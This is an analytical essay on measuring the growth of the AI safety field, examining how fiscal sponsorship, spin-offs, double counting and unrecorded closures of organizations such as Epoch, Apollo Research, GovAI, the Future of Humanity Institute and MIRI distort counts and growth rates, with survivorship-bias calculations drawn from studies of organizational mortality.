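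According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), the organization treats a sponsored project as one of its own programs if it legally owns the project's money and has the final say over its use. Its reported spending of $20.4 million in 2024 therefore includes spending by sponsored projects. At the end of that year, it held $6.6 million for eight of them, including $1.9 million for Apollo and $1.4 million for Epoch.

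A sponsored project normally files no tax return and has no entry in a charity register, so grant records are a better place to look for it. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* names Apollo, not its sponsor, as the recipient of $2.2 million. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* lists Epoch as the recipient of a $600,000 grant in 2024 and Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity, so a count that used only the receiving charity would omit Epoch.

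Nobody has published the share of AI safety organizations that have a fiscal sponsor. Rethink Priorities had supported 15 projects by the end of 2025, out of 195 expressions of interest, but some of these worked on animal welfare or other causes. SparkWell, a program of the nonprofit Anti Entropy, charges 7 percent and aims to make each project independent within two years. It launched with six projects, of which only AI Safety Brazil was clearly about AI safety. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is another sponsor. Convergence Analysis says only that it has "a handful" of outside teams.

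### Epoch AI and Apollo Research

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, but it dates its founding to April 2022. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a first grant, of $1.96 million, that June. Epoch AI's launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, named Rethink Priorities as the sponsor. The post must have appeared by September 21, 2022, when Rethink Priorities announced its sponsorship program and included Epoch among its projects.

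Epoch's own legal records start about two years later. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), filed on December 2, covers a Delaware corporation called Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc. The corporation's first tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, is for 2024 and reports revenue of $180,010 and no pay for the four officers.

Epoch AI lists a $4.1 million grant in April 2024, about 23 times the revenue on that return. The money presumably went to Rethink Priorities. The return does include $80,010 in contributions, almost exactly the $80,000 that Epoch lists from the funder Sentinel Bio in September 2024. A researcher with only the return would think that Epoch was a tiny group founded in 2024.

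Rethink Priorities now describes Epoch as a previously sponsored project, but the date of the split is unclear. They probably separated in 2025, since Epoch's new corporation paid its officers nothing in 2024 and Rethink Priorities still held money for Epoch at the end of that year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates Epoch to 2022, which seems right for a count of working organizations.

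Apollo Research's dates are clearer. Its launch announcement is dated May 29, 2023, and the version on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated a day later. It started with eight researchers and engineers. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply.

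Apollo became independent almost 32 months after its launch. The 2025 analysis gives its founding year as 2023, while a list based on legal independence would give 2026. A list drawn from charity registers might never include Apollo, because Apollo went from a sponsored project to a company.

The company bought intellectual property from Apollo's nonprofit side, whose future was undecided in January 2026. Apollo should stay a single entry if the nonprofit side only spends its remaining money, but might need a second if the nonprofit side hires its own staff and runs its own program.

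### Registrations that look like foundings

Dating Epoch to 2024 and Apollo to 2026 does not change the long-run growth rate of technical organizations, which stays at 24 percent a year. Late registration distorts the growth rate more when many projects leave a sponsor at about the same time.

This happened at Effective Ventures, a British charity that used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the trustees decided in November 2023 to turn all its sponsored projects into independent organizations. Four completed the process within five months:

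| Project | Left Effective Ventures |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | November 15, 2024 |
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | February 28, 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | March 31, 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers | April 11, 2025 |

All four projects already existed, but a decision by one board of trustees would make that winter look like a burst of foundings to anyone counting newly independent charities.

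Organizations can also register late for reasons other than sponsorship. The AI Now Institute received tax exemption in June 2025, according to Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, eight years after the founding year in the 2025 analysis. Official records can also give two dates for one organization. The 2025 analysis dates the London Initiative for Safe AI to 2023, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document SAFE AI LONDON LTD* shows that it became a company on June 19 of that year. But the Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD* dates its registration as a charity to January 14, 2025.

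The next table shows how late registration could change the count of non-technical organizations. It moves GovAI and Epoch to 2024, and Forethought and the AI Now Institute to 2025, and keeps the other 41 organizations in their original years.

| Year | Founded, as listed | Stock, as listed | Founded, four dates moved | Stock, four dates moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| 2023 | 7 | 32 | 7 | 28 |
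| 2024 | 11 | 43 | 13 | 41 |
| 2025 | 2 | 45 | 4 | 45 |

Moving four dates raises average annual growth between 2022 and 2025 from 22 to 29 percent. The growth rate of the curve fitted from 2010 only falls from 29 to 28 percent. Legal dates are therefore most misleading about recent growth, which is usually what people want to know.

### METR and GovAI

A spin-off is an organization that began as a team or project inside another. METR, which measures how well AI models can carry out tasks on their own, began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It announced on September 19, 2023, that it planned to separate from ARC, and on December 4 that it was independent and had a new name.

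The 2025 analysis dates METR to 2023, but there are also arguments for 2022 and 2024. METR describes 2023 as its "first full year of operation", which implies that the team started work in 2022. Wikipedia's entry, copied by Longterm Wiki, also gives 2022. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* has only one tax return, for 2024. Six of the 11 paid people on that return also received between $52,000 and $94,000 from a related organization. ARC may have kept them on its payroll for the first months of the year, but ProPublica's summary doesn't name the organization.

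METR's separation from ARC in December 2023 added an independent organization, because ARC carried on with its theoretical research, but it added no new team or researchers. A graph that shows METR appearing in 2023 can be right about the number of organizations and still give the wrong year for the start of METR's work.

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year, when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 2021 as the year it became an independent nonprofit. It also names two predecessors, a Yale research group from 2016 and an Oxford program from 2017. However, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) places the founding ten years before the report, which suggests it counts from the Yale group.

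An organization described as "independent" may still have a fiscal sponsor. When GovAI left Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism gave it what GovAI called "temporary fiscal sponsorship", which lasted about three years. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI* lists the incorporation date as August 7, 2024, three months before GovAI left its sponsor.

Here are the main dates for the four organizations:

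| Organization | Earliest work | Left its parent or sponsor | Year in the 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021, as volunteers | Probably 2025 | 2022 |
| Apollo Research | By May 2023 | January 2026 | 2023 |
| METR | 2022 | December 2023 | 2023 |
| GovAI | 2016, at Yale | 2021 (Oxford) and November 2024 (sponsor) | 2018 |

GovAI kept its mission and most of its research program when it left Oxford in 2021. Its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, had been a founding member of the Yale group. So 2021 is a good date for when the team stopped being part of another research organization, but not for when it started. The Future of Humanity Institute continued without it until 2024.

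The 2025 analysis counts GovAI from 2018 and the Future of Humanity Institute in the other table, so for three years the totals include both the parent organization and a group within it. This is reasonable when counting research groups, but it adds one too many to a count of independent organizations.

A researcher could handle these cases by adding two columns to the list, one for the parent organization and one for how the new organization began, as in Hannan and Freeman's union study. For METR, the two entries would be "ARC" and "split". The researcher could then report new teams and spin-offs separately.

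### Organizations in both 2025 tables

Some organizations do both technical and non-technical work, and six of them are in both tables of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*:

| Organization | Technical: founded | Technical: staff | Non-technical: founded | Non-technical: staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000, closed 2024 | 10 | 2024 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 2010 | 10 |
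| OpenAI | 2016 | 15 | 2016 | 10 |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 5 | 2022 | 5 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | 5 | 2022 | 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | 50 | 2023 | 25 |

The tables list 66 active technical organizations and 45 non-technical ones, which add up to 111. Five are counted twice, so the correct total is 106. The totals in the post's text, 67 and 49, add up to 116, which is ten too many. Five of the ten come from double counting, and the other five from differences between the text and the tables.

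MIRI is also listed twice, but it is never in both tables' totals for the same year, because the technical table lists it as closed in 2024 and the non-technical table lists it as founded that year. The two rows reflect its change from technical research to advocacy. A merged list should have one entry for MIRI, founded in 2000 and still active, which removes a closure and a founding that never happened.

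Double counting has little effect on the growth rate. An exponential curve fitted to the combined yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 gives 26 percent a year with the duplicates and 27 percent without them. The duplicates lower the rate slightly because they raise the early totals by a larger proportion. Counting Google DeepMind twice in 2010 adds one entry to a total of three organizations, while a later total of 106 gains five.

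Adding the 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff at the UK institute is correct as long as each person is in only one table. Adding Epoch's staff is more doubtful because both tables classify its work as forecasting, so the five people in one table could be among the 20 in the other.

McAleese agreed to add more leading AI companies to the non-technical table, which may create more duplicates, after a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence asked why it included Google DeepMind but not the others. Anthropic, for example, is already in the technical table, so adding its policy staff to the non-technical one would create another duplicate. Giving each organization the same identifier in both tables would let a program remove duplicates even when the names differ.

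### Counting Rethink Priorities in three ways

Even without duplicates, the total depends on whether one counts legal entities, named projects or independent teams. A legal entity is a registered company or charity. A named project is any team with its own public name. An independent team is one whose leaders decide what it works on, whoever legally employs them.

A project's independence can be hard to judge from outside, but Rethink Priorities makes a helpful distinction between projects it runs internally and externally sponsored projects, whose founders keep their decision-making authority. That authority is limited because the sponsor is legally responsible for the money.

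The table applies the three units to Rethink Priorities and its sponsored projects at the end of 2024, using Rethink Priorities' accounts and Epoch's corporate records. The last column includes only Rethink Priorities itself, which is in the 2025 analysis, and the parts that work mainly on AI.

| Unit | All causes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entities | 3 | 3 |
| Named projects | 13 | 4 |
| Independent teams | 9 | 3 |

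The three legal entities are Rethink Priorities, Epoch's new corporation, and a subsidiary through which Rethink Priorities employs its staff in Britain. The 13 named projects are Rethink Priorities, its eight sponsored projects and four of its internal programs. Without the internal programs, nine independent teams remain. The counts of 13 and nine are minimums, because the accounts list only projects that still had restricted money at year-end.

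For AI safety, there are three legal entities and three independent teams, but the two counts include different organizations. The legal count includes the British subsidiary, which exists to employ people, and omits Apollo. The independent teams are Rethink Priorities, Epoch and Apollo. Counting named projects gives four, because it adds Rethink Priorities' internal program on AI governance and strategy.

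Later events also affect the count differently depending on the unit used. When Apollo became a company in January 2026, the number of legal entities rose, but the number of independent teams did not. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' plans for 2026 understood that its AI governance team had left to become the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If the institute now sets its own agenda, it counts as an additional independent team, even if it has no legal entity of its own.

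Legal entities are the right unit for questions about tax, liability and who can receive a grant, but a poor measure of the number of research efforts, since one team may need several entities. GovAI, for example, has an American charity and a British subsidiary. Named projects suit a directory such as the AISafety.com map, because a newcomer looking for a job or a course doesn't need to know which legal entity runs each project.

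Independent teams are the best unit for measuring how fast the field grows. By this measure, Epoch counts from 2022, when its founders turned a volunteer group into a staffed organization, and Apollo counts from 2023. METR counts from December 2023, when it separated from its parent organization, and GovAI counts from 2021, unless evidence shows that they were already making their own decisions inside their parent organizations.

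A shared sponsor is not a reason to count two teams as one, nor does it confirm Bernholz and Blake's hypothesis that a small group of people is behind many AI organizations. Testing that hypothesis would require the names of founders and board members.

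## What counts as a closure

If a count tracks independent teams, an organization counts as closed from the day its last staff stop doing its work. That day is the counterpart of the operating date. The organization's name can stay on a register for years afterward, and some organizations listed as closed still have staff doing their work.

Seven different events can look like a closure:

| Event | What happens | Change in the stock |
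|---|---|---|
| Legal dissolution | A company or charity ceases to exist in law | −1 if the team also stops, otherwise 0 |
| Loss of a host | A university or sponsor stops housing the team | −1 if the team breaks up, 0 if it moves |
| Merger | Two teams combine under one leadership | −1 |
| Absorption | A team becomes a department of another organization | −1 |
| Renaming | The same team takes a new name | 0 |
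| Change of mission | The same organization takes up different work | 0 if the new work is still AI safety, otherwise −1 |
| Dormancy | The staff stop work but nobody dissolves the organization | −1, then +1 if work resumes |

A team can continue after losing its host. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and kept operating, and the AISafety.com map lists David Krueger's research group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, after a move from Cambridge. A change of legal form is even less reason to record a closure. Luthien, a nonprofit in the technical table of the 2025 analysis, is becoming a public benefit corporation, partly because a startup program it joined in early 2026 required a for-profit structure. The nonprofit may eventually dissolve, but the team is still working.

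Absorption is harder to see from outside. The forecasting group AI Impacts has its own row in the 2025 tables, while the map describes it as run by MIRI. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), AI Impacts is under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship and has its own restricted funding. It should stay in the stock of active organizations as long as its own leaders choose its research.

Dormancy is the most debatable row because some dormant organizations will return. But the stock is meant to show how many organizations are active, so it should exclude one that has had no staff for three years. If that organization comes back, the list should reopen its old entry with the original founding year, so that the revival is not counted as a new founding.

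### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is the field's best-documented closure, with a published closing statement and a long final report. According to the statement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. It studied existential risk, AI safety and other questions about the long-term future. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff.

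In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze fundraising and hiring at the institute, which it housed. Lead researchers and many junior ones then left and were not replaced. The institute also lost its largest team, GovAI, in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

Institute staff blamed the conflict on the university's bureaucracy, and Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account. But Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the institute's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 the head of its program for young researchers resigned with a letter criticizing Bostrom's management.

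When the institute closed, it had still not spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2018, because of the hiring freeze and the faculty's slow hiring. It did not close for lack of money, and anyone inferring closures from grant records would have thought it one of the organizations in the field least likely to close.

The end of the Future of Humanity Institute could be dated to any of three years. One is 2020, because the institute could only shrink from then on, and Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Another is 2023, when the faculty made its final decision. The table shows the number of active technical organizations under each choice, using the 2025 analysis for everything else.

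| Year | FHI ends in 2020 | FHI ends in 2023 | FHI ends in 2024 (as listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2020 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 2021 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 2022 | 38 | 39 | 39 |
| 2023 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| 2024 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

The choice of closure date mainly affects the figures for single years. Dating the closure to 2020 lowers that year's growth from 23 to 15 percent and raises its closure rate from zero to 8 percent, or one organization in 13. Using either of the earlier dates raises 2024 growth from 24 to 27 percent. The long-run growth rate is 24 percent with all three dates.

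The best closure date is 2024, because the institute was still working until then. After the freeze began, its researchers started a program on the moral status of AI systems and co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. People inside the institute knew from the decision of late 2023 that it would close, some months before the work stopped, much as a launch announcement can come before the work starts.

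No choice of closure year shows the decline. The 2025 analysis counts ten technical staff at the institute in every year until it closed, so it shows a sudden loss of ten people in 2024. The institute actually grew to several times its original size and then lost people for more than three years.

### Alumni and successors

In its closing statement, the institute took credit for inspiring an "ecosystem" of organizations and expected its alumni to continue their research elsewhere. It should still be removed from the stock, because its best-known offshoots already have their own entries. When the institute closed, GovAI had been independent for three years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had become the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk more than a decade earlier.

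If a closed organization's researchers leave one at a time for existing organizations, the closure reduces the number of organizations by one. If several leave together and set their own agenda, they count as a new organization, founded when they left. A successor should not be given the closed organization's founding year of 2005, because that would make a young group look old and hide a closure.

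The 2025 analysis dates Truthful AI, a research group led by institute alumnus Owain Evans, to 2016, but the institute's list of its key papers includes papers from 2017 and 2021 that he led. The technical table therefore probably counts his research at the institute as a second organization for several years. Dating Truthful AI from the year it became a separate group would remove the double counting.

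### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI's finances show no break in 2024, although its two entries in the 2025 tables imply that one organization closed that year and another replaced it. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million every year from 2019 to 2024, and expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025). In June 2026 it was still reporting large gifts (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

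What changed was the work, and that happened gradually:

- Technical research was MIRI's main focus until about 2022, the year its spending was lowest. MIRI (2024) cites its reduced ambitions in alignment research as one reason it had not needed a fundraiser since 2019.
- In 2023 it adopted a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research, as its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.
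- In mid-2024 it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

The year in the technical table is therefore the last of three defensible ones. MIRI could reasonably be removed from a count of technical groups, since it now supports only what it calls "a small amount" of in-house alignment research, but the list should record this as a change of category. If a change of direction counted as a closure and a new founding, MIRI would have closed at least twice, because it had already given up its original plan to build a self-improving AI.

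The Agent Foundations team disbanded after MIRI's leaders considered keeping it as a sponsored project but decided against it. In August 2024, one member reported having been out of a job for a little over a month (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). Supporters set up a network to raise money for several of the researchers, but it received relatively little, according to a comment on the newsletter, and the researchers mostly looked for funding individually. A count of organizations misses this loss because MIRI stays on the list. It misses the end of a safety team inside an AI company for the same reason.

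### A group that outlived its recorded closure

The third closure in the technical table is New York University's Alignment Research Group. The AISafety.com map does not list the group as closed, and in this case the map was right. On July 30, 2026, NYU announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for a new alliance of outside AI testers and given it $25,000 for its research on language models (NYU, 2026).

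The closure date probably comes from a change of leader. The table gives Sam Bowman's name next to the group's, and Bowman, who now works at Anthropic, writes of having led the group "during 2022-24". The university's announcement lists Bowman as one of three current leaders, so either the announcement or Bowman's account must be out of date. Bowman's departure would not by itself close the group, because the other two leaders, He He and Mengye Ren, are professors at the university.

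It is less clear whether the NYU Alignment Research Group should have its own entry. The group describes itself on its website as "a set of researchers" who overlap with several other groups at the university, and He's research group already has a separate row in the technical table. Restoring the Alignment Research Group could therefore count some people twice.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three closures, but only one of the organizations, the Future of Humanity Institute, ended. Correcting the other two entries lowers the 2024 closure rate from 6 percent to 2 percent, or one organization in 49. That rate is too low to believe for a field of small, grant-funded groups, and it is low because the tables omit other organizations that ended.

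### Endings missing from the tables

Four organizations published notices between 2022 and 2025 that amount to a closure, although none has a row in the 2025 tables.

The FTX Future Fund was a large funder of AI safety work, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its five-person team resigned on November 10, 2022, as FTX collapsed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues explained that they could no longer do their work or process grants. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignations the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The team's statement never mentioned a closure, but a fund with no staff and no means of paying its grants has stopped operating.

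AI Safety Support offered coaching, a newsletter and other help to people entering the field. In *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, co-founder JJ Hepburn announced an "indefinite pause" and said it had already lasted "a while". *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the shutdown to July 2023.

The legal charity of the same name continued to support other projects. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile built from Australian charity data, still lists it as registered in June 2026, with revenue of $5.7 million. Much of that money may belong to the projects it sponsors. The AISafety.com map describes AI Safety Support mainly as the home of a list of resources called Lots of Links. A count of independent teams would treat the original support program as closed by July 2023. A list that includes fiscal sponsors could keep the charity, but should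 label it as a fiscal sponsor.

The two endings may be connected. By July 2022 AI Safety Support had received $200,000 from the Future Fund, nearly half of the $425,000 in grants recorded in the forum entry. Hepburn blamed burnout and a long wait for a decision from another funder, which turned out to be short of money. Organizations that depend on the same few funders are likely to close around the same time.

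Ought, a nonprofit research lab, built an AI research assistant called Elicit. On September 25, 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. The board expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years" and thought they might resume if Elicit made money. Elicit had raised $9 million and said its mission was the same as Ought's.

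How to count Ought depends on whether Elicit is an AI safety organization. If it is, the team continues under a new name and the number of organizations stays the same, as when Apollo Research became a company. If Elicit is a maker of research software, one organization left the field in September 2023. In March 2026, the map had no entry for Elicit but still described Ought as a research lab, two and a half years after most of the staff had left.

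The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for stronger AI safety laws. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down unless it found new funding within 30 days. Around the end of May 2025, Kraus wrote in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that after two years the center was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future", although new donations might revive it.

A warning that an organization might close is not enough by itself to count as a closure. The organizers of a long-running training program published a similar appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, but the program was still listed on the map in March 2026.

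The next table gives the known endings, including the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Organization | Work stopped | Kind of ending | In the 2025 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | November 10, 2022 | Staff resigned when its funder collapsed | No |
| AI Safety Support | By July 2023 | Dormancy; the charity continues | No |
| Ought | September 2023, for the most part | Dormancy after a spin-off | No |
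| Future of Humanity Institute | April 16, 2024 | Loss of a host | Yes, closed in 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy | About the end of May 2025 | Dormancy for lack of money | No |

A list of research and policy groups could reasonably leave out the Future Fund and AI Safety Support. Leaving out Ought and the Center for AI Policy is harder to justify, since the tables contain many similar organizations. The center opened and closed between McAleese's two lists, so both its founding and its closure are missing. Even if McAleese had included it, the non-technical table would have shown it as active, because that table has no column for closures.

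None of these endings is from 2026. Apollo Research and Luthien changed their legal form that year but kept working, and a team that stopped in the past few months may not have told anyone yet.

### Why endings come to light late

When an organization launches, its founders are on the payroll and want applicants and donors to hear about it. By the time it closes, the people who could write an announcement are often exhausted, unpaid or in another job. Hepburn kept the closure notice for AI Safety Support short on the grounds that a longer explanation would probably never get written.

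Organizations also delay announcing a closure when they hope to return. AI Safety Support, Ought and the Center for AI Policy all left open the possibility of restarting, and a final announcement would have made it harder to find the money or staff to do so. The delay is sensible for the organization, but anyone compiling a list then has to decide whether a "pause" counts as a closure.

The Future of Humanity Institute was an exception. On the day it closed, a statement replaced its website, and Sandberg wrote a final report of more than 60 pages. Few small groups have the reputation or the staff for that. The five endings in the table are known because someone wrote about them, so they overrepresent organizations with a following. Encultured AI, the video game startup that disappeared from McAleese's lists after 2022, may be a more typical case. It may have closed or changed its business,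 or McAleese may have forgotten to list it.

An organization's silence is weaker evidence of closure than an announcement. MIRI sent no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. A researcher who treated a year without news as a closure would have removed MIRI from the count of active organizations, although MIRI was spending more than $5 million a year and preparing its new strategy.

A better method is to record both the last day with evidence of activity and the first day with evidence that work had stopped, for every organization that might have closed. The closure lies between these dates. For the Center for AI Policy, they are days apart. Encultured AI has only the first date, which is September 2022 at the earliest, and its entry should be marked "unknown" until someone asks its founders.

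## How missing closures distort the growth curve

Because of survivorship bias, a list that omits closed organizations undercounts the organizations active in past years and overstates the field's growth. The size of the error depends on the closure rate. The published technical table implies a closure rate of about 1 percent a year, which is probably too low.

### The growth rate of a list of survivors

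Suppose that foundings grow at a constant rate *g* and that active organizations close at a constant rate *h*. The number founded in year *t* is then proportional to e^(*gt*). By year *T*, when someone compiles a list, a share e^(−*h*(*T*−*t*)) of them is still active. The number of organizations on the list that date from year *t* is therefore proportional to

e^(*gt*) · e^(−*h*(*T*−*t*)) = e^(−*hT*) · e^((*g*+*h*)*t*)

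The factor e^(−*hT*) is the same for every cohort, so the cohorts on the list grow at *g* + *h* instead of *g*, and so do yearly totals built from them. Older cohorts have simply had more time to lose members. With *g* and *h* as yearly percentages, the measured growth rate *g*′ is

1 + *g*′ = (1 + *g*) / (1 − *h*)

If a fraction *h* of organizations closes each year, only *N*(1 − *h*)^(*T*−*t*) of the *N* organizations active in year *t* are left in year *T*. A list of survivors gives that smaller number for year *t*, whether or not foundings grew steadily.

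Even a field that isn't growing can appear to grow. Take one with 100 active organizations, where 10 open and 10 close every year. The stock stays at 100, but someone who lists the survivors in year 10 and counts backward gets this:

| Year | Active at the time | Of these, still active in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 |
| 2 | 100 | 43 |
| 4 | 100 | 53 |
| 6 | 100 | 66 |
| 8 | 100 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

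The survivors suggest that the field almost tripled in ten years, at 11 percent a year.

The formula can also be used to calculate the true growth rate from the measured one. If the measured rate is 24 percent, the closure rate is 5 percent and nobody recorded any closures, the true growth rate is 1.24 × 0.95 − 1, or about 18 percent. The next table gives the result for other closure rates.

| Unrecorded closures per year | True growth per year | Time to double | Share of organizations active ten years ago that are still on the list |
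|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3.2 years | 100% |
| 2% | 22% | 3.6 years | 82% |
| 5% | 18% | 4.2 years | 60% |
| 10% | 12% | 6.3 years | 35% |
| 19.4% | 0% | Never | 12% |

If a list includes some closures, *h* is the rate of the missing closures only. If *h* is 5 percent, the number of active technical organizations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would be about 8 instead of 5 in 2015 and about 21 instead of 16 in 2020, but still 66 in 2025. The fitted growth rate for non-technical organizations would be 23 percent instead of 29 percent.

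### Closed organizations that stay on a list

A list can also go wrong by never removing anyone. Its total is then the number of organizations ever founded, which grows at the same rate *g* as the true stock once growth is steady. The growth rate is right, but the total is too high by a factor of

(*g* + *h*) / *g*

With 18 percent growth and 5 percent closures, a list that misses closures would overstate the number of active organizations by a factor of 1.28. Of 66 organizations listed as active, only about 52 would still be active.

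Most lists probably make both errors. Compilers learn of closures late, so they tend to keep groups that stopped work recently and miss those that stopped long ago. This makes the latest totals too high and the early ones too low, both of which make growth look faster. McAleese visited the organizations' websites, which would identify closed groups whose sites were gone but miss those whose sites were still online.

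### Three closures in 277 organization-years

An organization-year is one organization active for one year. The 69 rows in the technical table add up to 277 organization-years, counting from each founding year to the year of closure, or to 2025 if the table lists no closure. The table has three closures, so the closure rate is 3 / 277, or 1.1 percent a year.

That is low compared with other small organizations. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (Yang and Aldrich, 2012) reviews earlier estimates, including a 1986 study of voluntary social service organizations by Singh, Tucker and House. Those organizations closed at a rate of 5.2 percent in their first year, 3.7 percent in their fifth and 2.7 percent in their tenth. Over 277 organization-years, rates in this range would produce about 7 to 14 closures.

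The best single estimate is about 11 expected closures, near the middle of the range. It interpolates closure rates between the first, fifth and tenth years of an organization's life and applies the last rate to older organizations. AI safety organizations are young, and 192 of the 277 organization-years fall in the first five years. If 11 were the true average, chance alone would produce three or fewer closures less than 1 percent of the time. The gap is wider still because, of the three organizations counted as closed, only the Future of Humanity Institute shut down.

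AI safety organizations may last longer than typical charities. Many of the groups in the table belong to a university or a large company, and a professor's research group can continue for as long as the professor has a job. Google DeepMind's safety team is also hard to compare with a charity that has to raise its own budget every year.

Money may also have kept the independent groups open. *“The liability of newness” revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) describes a theory that new organizations enjoy a "honeymoon" while they spend their starting resources, so closures peak some time after founding. If that is true of grant-funded research groups, many closures have only been postponed. Of the 69 organizations in the table, 48 date from 2021 to 2024, and some may still be spending their first large grants. A group can close quickly when its money runs out. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI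 Safety Support* attributed that closure entirely to lack of funding, and added that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on.

According to Yang and Aldrich's 2012 review, old American labor unions closed at a rate of about 1.2 percent a year, almost the same as in the technical table. But only half of unions survived their first 20 years, a period with a cumulative hazard of about 0.7. It would be surprising if AI safety groups in their first few years were as durable as unions that had survived for decades.

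The rows that McAleese added in 2025 are another reason to suspect missing closures. All three recorded closures are among the 20 groups carried over from the 2022 list. The other 49 rows cover 134 organization-years and include no closures. Even at a closure rate of 2.7 percent a year, one would expect between three and four, and the chance of none would be about 3 percent. These organizations could be durable, or the 2025 search could have found only organizations that were still active.

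The non-technical table can't settle the question because it has no column for closures. Its 45 organizations add up to 208 organization-years. At the closure rates for social service organizations, a field with that many organization-years would have had about 6 to 11 closures.

### What researchers miss when they start watching late

Yang and Aldrich measured the effect of missing early failures in a much larger group, new American businesses. They used data from the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics II, whose interviewers screened 31,845 adults in 2005 and selected 1,214 who were starting a business. These founders had taken some practical step in the past year and had not yet reached a steady profit. Interviewers then contacted each founder every year until the founder gave up.

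Most studies of business failure start from official or commercial registers, but the panel started from people, so it included ventures that never appeared in a register. Yang and Aldrich analyzed 1,100 ventures and dated each from its founders' first activity, such as making a plan. By the last interviews they used, about half had registered with a government agency, on average 18 months after that first activity. Only about 10 percent had an entry with Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells business information, after an average of 62 months.

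Ventures that had registered with an agency, joined a trade association or obtained a Dun & Bradstreet entry survived much more often than the rest. Ventures with a Dun & Bradstreet entry closed at 39 percent of the rate of those without one. Adjusting for the founders' experience and the venture's finances raised that figure only to 47 percent, so a study of listed ventures would have understated failure even with these adjustments.

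A launch post or an entry on the AISafety.com map records an AI safety group roughly as a business register records a company. Groups recorded this way have already survived the period in which many others give up.

The panel also left out some failures. Half of the ventures were more than a year old at the first interview, and others that began at the same time had already failed. This is left truncation, the omission of organizations that failed before anyone began recording them. An AI safety example is AISafety.com, described in the full title of *Retrospective* as a "failed alignment startup". It is missing from both 2025 tables. The website with the map now has the same name, so a quick check that the name was still in use would suggest that the startup had survived.

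Yang and Aldrich corrected for left truncation by counting a venture as at risk of failure only from the age at which interviewers first reached it. If a venture was 15 months old at its first interview, the calculation leaves out its first 15 months, because it could not have joined the panel if it had failed in that time. Common statistical programs include this method, called the conditional likelihood approach.

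One alternative, dropping every venture that was more than nine months old at the first interview, would have removed about 60 percent of the sample. Yang and Aldrich also argue that it introduces a new bias, because it selects ventures by how long they have lasted, which is what the study is meant to measure.

Yang and Aldrich's data contained 453 closures with or without the correction, but the correction reduced the number of spells, or stretches of a venture's life in which it could have failed, from 9,472 to 4,983. If the spells are of similar length, the correction almost doubles the closure rate. Over the first 40 months, the survival curve fell steeply with the correction and hardly at all without it.

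Estimates of survival to the fifth year in earlier studies range from 20 to 70 percent, and left truncation may help explain the spread. Yang and Aldrich acknowledge that they can't say how much, since the studies also covered different industries, countries and periods.

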